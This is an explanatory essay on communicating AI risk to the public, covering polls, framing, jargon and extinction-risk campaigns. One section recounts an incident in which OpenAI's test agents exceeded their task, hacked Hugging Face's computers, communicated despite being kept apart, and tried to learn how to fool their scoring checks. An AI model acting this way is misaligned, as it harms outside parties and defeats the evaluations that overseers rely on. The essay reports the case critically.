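# Communicating AI risk to the public, schools and community groups

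## What people outside the field think about AI risk

Communicating AI risk means explaining to people who do not work on AI what harm it might do, how likely that harm is and what anyone could do about it. Researchers, campaigners, teachers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies do this work. Their audiences include newspaper readers, school classes and parish groups, and most of these people already have opinions about AI.

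The best-known public warning about AI risk is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues against leading with extinction at all, but rates the statement as apparently the most successful effort of its kind at attracting public and press attention.

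*AI risk* covers all the possible harms from AI, from those happening now to human extinction. It includes a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and a future system that nobody can switch off. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future, as would happen if AI systems came to run armies and governments and people could never regain control of them. *Present harms* are those already occurring or close at hand, such as biased decisions (for example, a hiring program that marks down applications from women), job loss, deepfakes (realistic but fake video or audio) and damage to children's mental health.

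Anyone who speaks about AI risk has to choose what to stress. This choice is called a *frame*, and it suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do. Listeners will think of retraining if a speaker describes layoffs at a call centre as an inevitable result of automation, but they may think of labour law if she describes them as the owners' decision. *Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, which differs from how worried they say they are when asked. For example, a voter can tell a pollster that AI frightens her and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

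Speakers also make assumptions about why the public disagrees with experts. Under the *deficit model*, the public lacks information, so supplying facts will fix the disagreement. A speaker follows this model when he meets every doubt about AI takeover with another slide on what the latest systems can do. Under the *dialogue model*, experts and the public exchange knowledge and concerns, and both may change their minds. A researcher follows this model when she asks a union branch what AI has done to its members' jobs and rewrites her talk after hearing the answers.

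### How worried people say they are

The newest polls are American and followed a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that act on their own, outside the limits people set), when even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The adults came from a panel that NORC, a survey organisation, recruits by random selection. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

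Most adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the summer's events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in a survey of 17 to 23 February 2026. On a similar question in a poll of 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) put it at 71%. These figures are not strictly comparable (16% of Pew's respondents were not sure), but they leave little room for a large rise over the summer. On a broader question, 53% of adults in a national poll that Quinnipiac University released on 30 September expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Those shares had changed little since March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

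Some evidence points the other way. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). Perhaps the warnings deepened the worry of people who were already worried, which a question about pace would miss. Concern has clearly risen over a longer period. Pew has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when only 10% were more excited.

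Although people worry about AI, more want to slow its development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 36% said people had made AI a smaller deal than it really is, while 21% said a bigger one. Almost three-quarters thought it extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is, so a speaker who explains it is offering something that most people say matters.

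### Two polls on extinction

Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent of people said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, with a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for questions asked of only half the sample. Ipsos asked how great the risk was of each of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

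The two results are forty points apart, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two weeks. The polls differ in at least three ways. First, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, while Ipsos asked how large the risk was, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are. Second, it is much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it poses a high risk of extinction, since nearly anything could potentially threaten survival. Third, Quinnipiac's headline figure combines two levels of concern, whereas the Ipsos figure includes only the highest level of risk. Counting only the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned removes most of the gap.

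Polls published within a few weeks of each other support both the claim that "three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could end humanity", which campaigners will favour, and the claim that "only a third see a high risk of extinction", which sceptics will favour. A more careful summary is that a bit over a third of American adults are strongly worried and about as many again are mildly worried. A quarter told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

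### Who is more worried

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that works to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, across the survey as a whole, women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents in general, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. The polls from the autumn of 2026 are all American, so a speaker in Warsaw or Lyon can't assume that local opinion matches them, especially on anything that touches American party politics.

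Views of AI risk have begun to differ considerably by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI are very serious. These pollsters draw their samples differently and did not all ask the same question, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but a gap of 5 points or less has probably grown to about 20. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which may be part of the reason. The parties still agree that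 the government should keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that this is extremely or very important, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

Younger adults are now more pessimistic about AI than older adults. Sixty-five percent of Americans under 30 told Ipsos that AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. In the spring, YouGov had found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 28% of adults under 45 content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older adults.

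This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people less afraid of it, because young adults have also been the quickest to take it up. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears gives the idea some support. It questioned 1,221 adults from 7 to 21 April 2026, and 55% of those who never use AI tools were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, compared with 46% of those who use them at least weekly. The Greek news site Gazzetta points out in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that this is a correlation. People who dislike AI may avoid using it.

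### What people name when nobody prompts them

Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, reported in *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), asked adults to rate the risks of AI for society. Respondents explained their ratings in their own words, so they weren't prompted with a list of risks they might never have raised. Fifty-seven percent rated the risks as high or very high. When those people gave their main reason, 27% wrote about the loss of human abilities and connections, for example that AI makes people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% wrote about false information, and 17% about whether people can control AI.

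Seventeen percent of 57% is roughly one adult in ten. That figure overstates how many had existential risk in mind, because the control answers include ordinary worries about regulation, such as one man's prediction that society will be too slow to regulate a fast-moving technology. But Pew counted only each person's main reason and asked a year before the warnings of 2026, so the share who would bring up loss of control today may well be higher.

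Asking people about specific risks changes how many endorse each one, but extinction still does not rank first. In the October Ipsos poll, majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). Extinction came below all of these, at 33%. People also tend to worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

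Individuals' views do not always fit neatly into these categories. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, the film in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said that people relate to it. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added, in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His answer includes both a present harm and an existential risk, and he sees no role for himself in dealing with either. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to write assignments but is deeply worried about its effect on children.

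### How AI ranks against other problems

None of the figures so far measures how important people consider AI risk relative to other issues. Even AP-NORC's question about government priorities compared only goals within AI policy, so the eight in ten who want human control did not say they would put it ahead of health care or wages.

Without prompting, people in Seismic's five-country survey ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems, though only 31% were confident that AI will benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and research in which the public considers a catastrophe unlikely. Together, these results suggest that many people find the prospect worrying when someone raises it, but doubt that it will happen and have more pressing concerns.

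Trippenbach and colleagues add some evidence from search behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Center for AI Safety's statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Some caution is warranted because three of the paper's four authors work for Seismic or for a campaign agency, and the low ranking supports their case for a different message. However, they note that surveys going back to 2019 show the same low salience.

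It is harder to establish whether AI has climbed since June 2025. In Chapman's survey of April 2026, harm to politics from AI ranked third among all fears, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Corrupt officials came first, at 61.1%, and a new world war second. AI's high placing may not reflect a rise in concern, because this was the first year in which the researchers included questions specifically about AI worries. The ranking is also based on how many people said they were afraid of each item, so it again measures stated concern rather than a choice between issues.

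AI has entered election campaigns through data centres, which were an issue in major races before the November 2026 midterms. In the October Ipsos poll, 72% of adults opposed a new data centre in their own community. However, a person can oppose one because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about AI risk.

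## Why arguments written for specialists often fail with other audiences

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that the public would worry about existential risk if it heard the argument, though people who already worry often suppose it would. In a footnote to fellow members of "the AI safety community", they point out that early warnings of mortal danger moved those readers to act, which makes it hard for them to imagine that the same warnings wouldn't move most people. They think these readers are unusual. The warnings may fail partly because most people avoid thinking about death. A simpler problem is that specialists skip the steps that everyone they normally talk to already accepts.

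### What specialists leave out

A listener may well ask why a machine would want to hurt anybody. Most specialists argue that a system could do great harm without wanting to, while pursuing some other goal, much as a factory owner can poison a river without having anything against the people downstream. If a speaker doesn't explain this, "AI takeover" sounds like the plot of *Terminator*, and the listener responds to the film by saying that computers have no feelings and that someone can always unplug them. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such films help people imagine a loss of control but also leave them thinking that it belongs with "superhero villains".

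A recent case is a better example than a film. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them test problems and had not asked them to attack anyone. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that their actions do not prove consciousness, a human-like motive or a general hostile goal. But it would be wrong to call the episode an innocent mistake. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the systems recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigation also describes one system's action as "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". A speaker can fairly say that the systems did not need to hate anyone to do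 this, but should claim no more than that.

Specialists also tend to assume that current trends will continue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and added that "progress is not slowing", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Colleagues who have watched AI improve for several years need little convincing, but someone who remembers hearing that driverless cars would soon be everywhere may hear another sales pitch. There is some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI and were both preparing to offer shares to the public. Sceptics have long seen the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and he was leaving the industry when he wrote it. Even so, a speaker has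 to explain why this trend should last when others did not.

Arguments written for specialists can also leave out a step when they involve small probabilities. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. About eight billion people are alive, and 1% of that is 80 million, so a specialist may say that the risk amounts to 80 million "expected" deaths and deserves priority over many problems that are certain but smaller. To a nurse on an understaffed ward, this can sound like an instruction to ignore the problems there for something with a 99% chance of not happening. The 80 million figure is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, and she could also object that anyone can invent a catastrophe, attach a small probability to it and demand attention.

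The idea that a small chance of disaster can justify precautions is familiar, since airlines ground planes over faults that would rarely cause a crash. But people dispute whether the 1% estimate for AI has any basis. Many of those who warn about AI do not think the chance is small. Coxon wrote that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. A speaker who agrees with them, but argues from a 1% chance because it seems easier to accept, is hiding her real view, and her audience may resent it when they find out.

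Percentages also cause misunderstanding. When a specialist says there is a 10% chance of extinction, she usually means how strongly she believes it will happen, roughly the odds at which she would bet on it. People can check a weather forecaster's 10%, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days that get that forecast, but nobody can check an extinction estimate this way. Listeners who don't know the difference may take the specialist's figure for a measurement or decide that she made it up.

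Readers can mistake a number for a probability when it isn't one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She was describing how far things had gone, but someone who sees the phrase in a headline could easily read it as better-than-even odds. The incident doesn't provide a basis for estimating odds because, as Dubach points out, one unusual test, run with reduced safeguards, cannot show how often AI systems will behave like this.

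### Why doubling is hard to picture

*Exponential growth bias* is people's tendency to underestimate the growth of something that multiplies by the same amount in each period. Comparing two imaginary AI systems shows the size of the error. Both start out able to do a job that takes a person one hour. The length of job the first can manage doubles every six months, while the second gains one hour every six months.

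| Time from now | Doubling every six months | Adding an hour every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 years | 256 hours | 9 hours |
| 5 years | 1,024 hours | 11 hours |

Ten doublings in five years turn one hour into 1,024 hours, or about six months of one person's work at 40 hours a week. The other system still can't finish two full days of work. After the first year the two differ by only an hour, so a person judging from experience could reasonably expect either future. About half of the growth comes in the last six months, when the figure goes from 512 hours to 1,024.

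Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments on people's bias in judging exponential growth, going back to a 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria that found it to be widespread. They also cite a 2021 study by Schonger and Sele in which even highly educated people made the error, including people who knew about the bias. If that is right, telling an audience that humans are bad at exponential growth will not help much, and a speaker would probably do better to work through the numbers with them.

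Trippenbach and colleagues use the bias to explain the reception of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI advances at a rapidly increasing pace. It got press attention, but they argue that the public dismissed it because such growth feels unrealistic. This is plausible, but some readers may follow the arithmetic and doubt that the doubling will continue. Bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food, and early on nobody can tell from the curve whether growth will level off. The experiments show that people miscalculate steady doubling, but they can't establish that AI will keep doubling, so it is rude and sometimes wrong for a speaker to attribute every doubt to the bias.

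### Words that change meaning

Familiar words can cause more misunderstanding than unfamiliar ones. People ask what an unfamiliar word means, but two people can use a familiar one for an hour without noticing that they understand it differently.

Among people who worry about existential risk, *AI safety* mostly means preventing a loss of human control, but in schools it often means protecting privacy and dealing with faked media. Gracey's *AI Safety for Grades 7–12*, written for American teachers, covers both, along with consent. In one example, someone takes a ninth-grader's yearbook photo from Instagram, uses an app to "undress" her and posts the result in a group chat. In another, a caller uses a clone of a coach's voice to abuse a student. Gracey wants students to get a clear yes before they upload a classmate's picture, and to report harmful images instead of forwarding them. Bowley's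 *Lessons in AI* describes an "AI safety" module for British pupils aged 11 to 14, part of a free programme developed with Google DeepMind. Its lessons cover personal data, believable fakes and the responsible use of AI tools.

Neither use is wrong. Bowley quotes the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), whose definition covers deliberate and accidental harms to anyone from one person to the whole world, which includes both a faked photo and human extinction. A third use appears in a comment by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, which OpenAI (2026) published with its first account of the break-in. He said that AI safety would be solved with "broad access to AI for every defender", and he seems to have meant mainly the defence of computer systems against attack.

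Confusion about what "AI safety" means matters most when someone from the field visits a school. A head teacher who agrees to a talk on AI safety may expect to hear about deepfakes when the visitor has prepared to talk about human extinction. A parent who hears that the school already teaches AI safety might wrongly assume that her son has discussed whether people could lose control of AI. A sentence in the invitation saying what the talk will cover would prevent both misunderstandings.

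In AI research, *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Specialists would find that alarming from someone with his job, but his title might make other people think of car wheels or, if they teach, of matching lessons to a curriculum. The word can also make serious events sound minor. After OpenAI's models took actions that included breaking into another company, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) described those actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which to most people suggests that something was slightly out of place.

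The word *agent* sounds more dramatic than it is. Mother Jones explains it as the industry's term for AI that carries out digital tasks autonomously, but most people know the word from estate agents and secret agents. An estate agent acts on somebody's instructions, so "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" could suggest that OpenAI ordered the attack. "Rogue agents" brings to mind spies. The word also misleads people who try to count the AIs involved. Hundreds of agents took part, but Wijk and colleagues believe that about 95% of them were copies of a single model, running separately.

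The word "autonomous" needs similar care. Dubach explains that no person approved each step, but people still chose the goal, the test, the tools and the permissions. Specialists sometimes make this harder by describing AI in human terms. One researcher wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure". Researchers have begun to test how such descriptions affect readers.

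### How one story changed as it spread

The Hugging Face incident also shows what can happen to facts before they reach the public. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems' abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August 2026. In September, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026), an opinion piece by the chair of a county health board and the founder of a character-education programme. The piece begins by retelling the incident.

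In their version, an OpenAI test model escaped its test environment, got into another company's servers and "stole answers to cheat on its own evaluation". Coxon resigned "days later", and his post prompted a wave of expert warnings.

Wijk and colleagues found a different motive in the agents' written reasoning. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had been given tasks that an unintended flaw made impossible. They had already found a way to work out the expected answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them, so the answers alone seemed useless. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim in attacking Hugging Face was learning how the scorer worked "rather than stealing answer keys". This is like a pupil breaking into the school office to find out how the teacher catches cheats. OpenAI was not actually running the check that the agents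 were trying to beat.

The right response depends on this difference. If the agents were looking for answers, a company could solve much of the problem by securing the answers. If they were learning to fool the scorer, people have to ask how far they can trust the tests meant to show whether a system is safe.

Bernard and McNall repeated an official account that better evidence had since overtaken. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions". According to Dubach, Hugging Face toned down its own wording about answer keys on 30 July, though Dubach still thought in August that the search for solutions was a reasonable interpretation. The newer account is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. The AI made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It is therefore fairer to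 call the newspaper's version out of date than false.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, eight weeks after the attack, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in it and 13 days after the METR report. The columnists' "days later" fits only the report, which they don't mention, and it makes it look as though he resigned over the attack. According to Fortune, he said he resigned because Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

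The warnings began before Coxon's post. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported on 29 August that OpenAI had helped rally the industry behind an open letter of alarm that week. Bernard and McNall open their article with the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about human extinction. Still, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so many readers may have first seen the warnings there.

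Retelling a story can make it less frightening. Bernard and McNall wrote about one model, so they left out what many specialists found most disturbing. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) exaggerated by putting "thousands" of agents on the message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* got both numbers right, which shows that a short opinion piece has room for them.

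Bernard and McNall also write that no human told the model to do this, which is true of the attack itself. But OpenAI had chosen a hacking test and reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A reader who doesn't know this may think an ordinary chatbot could break into a company while helping with homework.

Dubach suggests a way to keep such stories accurate in plain language. He labels each claim as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation of the evidence), unknown or corrected. The claim about the theft of answers was an assessment in July, and a speaker in September could have said: "OpenAI first thought the agents were trying to get the answers, but investigators now think they were mainly trying to learn how to fool the marking." That takes a few seconds longer, but it shows the audience that the experts changed their minds.

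### A specialist paragraph, rewritten

Trippenbach and colleagues give good advice on reaching the public, but they wrote their paper for people in the field, and it contains a passage that few others could follow. They argue that AI urgently needs regulation and that, to see why, people must grasp "the exponential and accelerating potential of recursive self-improvement" and its "compounding effect on shortening timelines to transformational AI". *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, and *transformational AI* is AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

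The following version for a general reader is an illustration and does not come from their paper:

> AI companies now use AI to help build their next AI systems. If each new system is better at this work than the last, the next one could arrive sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Nobody knows how long this could go on. Progress might slow down if companies run short of chips or electricity, or if the remaining problems are much harder. But if progress does speed up, a government that waits for obvious trouble could have only months to pass laws that normally take years.

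The rewrite omits how fast the growth would be. "Sooner still" could describe growth that speeds up only slightly, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues mean exponential, accelerating growth. Without "transformational AI", the reader also doesn't learn what these systems would be able to do, and so might wonder why anyone would need to hurry. The rewrite adds doubts about chips, electricity and harder problems because a general reader has not already agreed that the trend will continue. But these doubts also weaken the case for urgency, and a specialist could fairly complain that this is not quite the same argument.

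## The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

The rewritten paragraph never mentions that anyone might die, and some campaigners would call this its worst fault. They believe that AI systems far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that anyone who agrees should say so in those words, whether to a minister, a journalist or a neighbour.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and communication for this reason. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in several countries and buys advertising. PauseAI is a protest movement that wants to halt work on the most powerful systems. The Existential Risk Observatory tries to reach the public through the news media and has tested how articles and videos affect American and Dutch audiences.

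### Why a softer message might not do

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it aims to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, though it still wants people to build smarter-than-human systems once they know how to do so safely. For a shutdown, governments would have to give up economic growth and perhaps a military advantage, which no minister would do to prevent a harm such as biased hiring software. MIRI therefore expects that unless lawmakers understand that a bill's purpose is to keep everyone alive, they will weaken it until it is useless.

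ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue on its behalf that the public has to worry about extinction in particular, because a general dislike of AI leads to half-measures. Someone who is angry about deepfakes may be content with a law against them, which would not stop a company from building superintelligence. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes and still considers them a problem. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction, and it counts any time its staff spend promoting other issues, such as job loss, as a failure.

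Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks a softened message has already failed once. His example, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because politicians were discussing AI regulation in terms of competition with China or protection for big companies, not survival. He admits the episode fits both views, so it is weak evidence for either.

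Softening can also make a speaker look dishonest. If she says that AI may kill everyone and then asks only for an annual report, listeners may suspect that she doesn't believe her own warning or is hiding what she really wants. Soares calls this "fishy". Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Miotti and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who once said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a senator asked whether he had meant the threat to jobs, Altman talked about employment without correcting the senator.

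This is the most persuasive part of the case because it applies even to speakers who want safety audits rather than a shutdown.

Campaigners for stating the risk plainly also say that people accept the claim more easily than specialists assume. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most people have never heard it, while policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading them. ControlAI has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and reports that, most of the time, nobody had explained extinction risk to them before.

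Recent polls support the claim about plausibility. From 13 to 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, although "moderate" is a mild answer and the poll began five days after Coxon's resignation. But these results also weaken Alfour's diagnosis. If most Americans have now heard the claim and find it at least somewhat plausible, they may need something other than to hear it again, especially as people have tended to rank AI below other problems.

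### A book, some videos and many advertisements

MIRI's 2024 strategy called for a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference to cover the complications. The book appeared in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that nothing will stop AI at the human level, and that a system may not keep the goals engineers specify in training. Engineers also "grow" these systems instead of designing them, so they cannot inspect a system's plans. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that if a company builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

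Soares treats the advance praise for the book as evidence that people are ready for blunt warnings. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, and most celebrities didn't answer emails. To his credit, Soares reports these refusals, but they mean the endorsements come from the people most willing to give them.

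The book also reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to the introduction to an interview with Soares in Persuasion. Its place on the list is hard to interpret because some buyers already agreed with it. Soares had asked supporters to order early, since early orders help a book onto such lists. He had also hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours might be taking the danger seriously by the end of 2025. But in March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had "moved on" since the warnings of 2023. That same month, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard, where Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Attention returned in the summer and autumn, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation.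 The book may have prepared some readers to take those events seriously, but its sales can't show whether it did.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a book with such a title should be full of evidence that everyone will die, and that this one is not. They have a stake in the argument too, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

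Online video lets the public hear from researchers directly. In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and considered that absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are frightened, but they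 can't be used to estimate how many.

ControlAI has worked 14 times, sometimes for payment, with online video makers, including the science presenter Hank Green. It also publishes detailed, self-reported figures on its reach. These include about 200 million impressions in the United States, paid and unpaid, where an impression is one showing of an advert or post to one person, however briefly. That is less than one per American adult, while ControlAI assumes that a person must see each message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. About 30,000 supporters have sent over 200,000 messages to lawmakers, or roughly seven each.

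Miotti and colleagues estimate that $16 million of advertising would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions, at typical YouTube prices of $3 to $23 per thousand. They think a total budget of $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, though they say this estimate is mostly gut feeling.

In Britain, more than 110 lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign statement, including about half of those it briefed. This is impressive for a staff of fewer than 15. But the lawmakers signed a call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" that does not mention a ban. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* says the briefings also end with a request to support binding regulation, so a signature doesn't show that a lawmaker supports a ban. ControlAI speaks plainly about the danger but has asked these lawmakers for less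 than it wants. Soares criticised something similar in SB 1047.

Documentary film, which MIRI listed as a possibility in 2024, has the same measurement problem. Ticket sales show only how many people watched, so researchers had to follow the audiences of earlier issue films to find out whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

### What AI researchers think about extinction

In its strategy, MIRI calls it a "central truth" that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. Many people who study AI would not accept this, so a speaker who repeats it as fact presents a contested forecast as settled.

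AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people took part. Participants estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Among the 1,321 who answered this wording of the question, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

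AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%, but the mean is about 18%. A campaigner who quotes only the mean, or a sceptic who quotes only the median, gives an accurate figure but hides how much the researchers disagree.

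These figures warrant caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and only about 10% replied, and people who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer. On the other hand, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the question in the 2023 round inflates the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. But the newest round shows how much wording can matter. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

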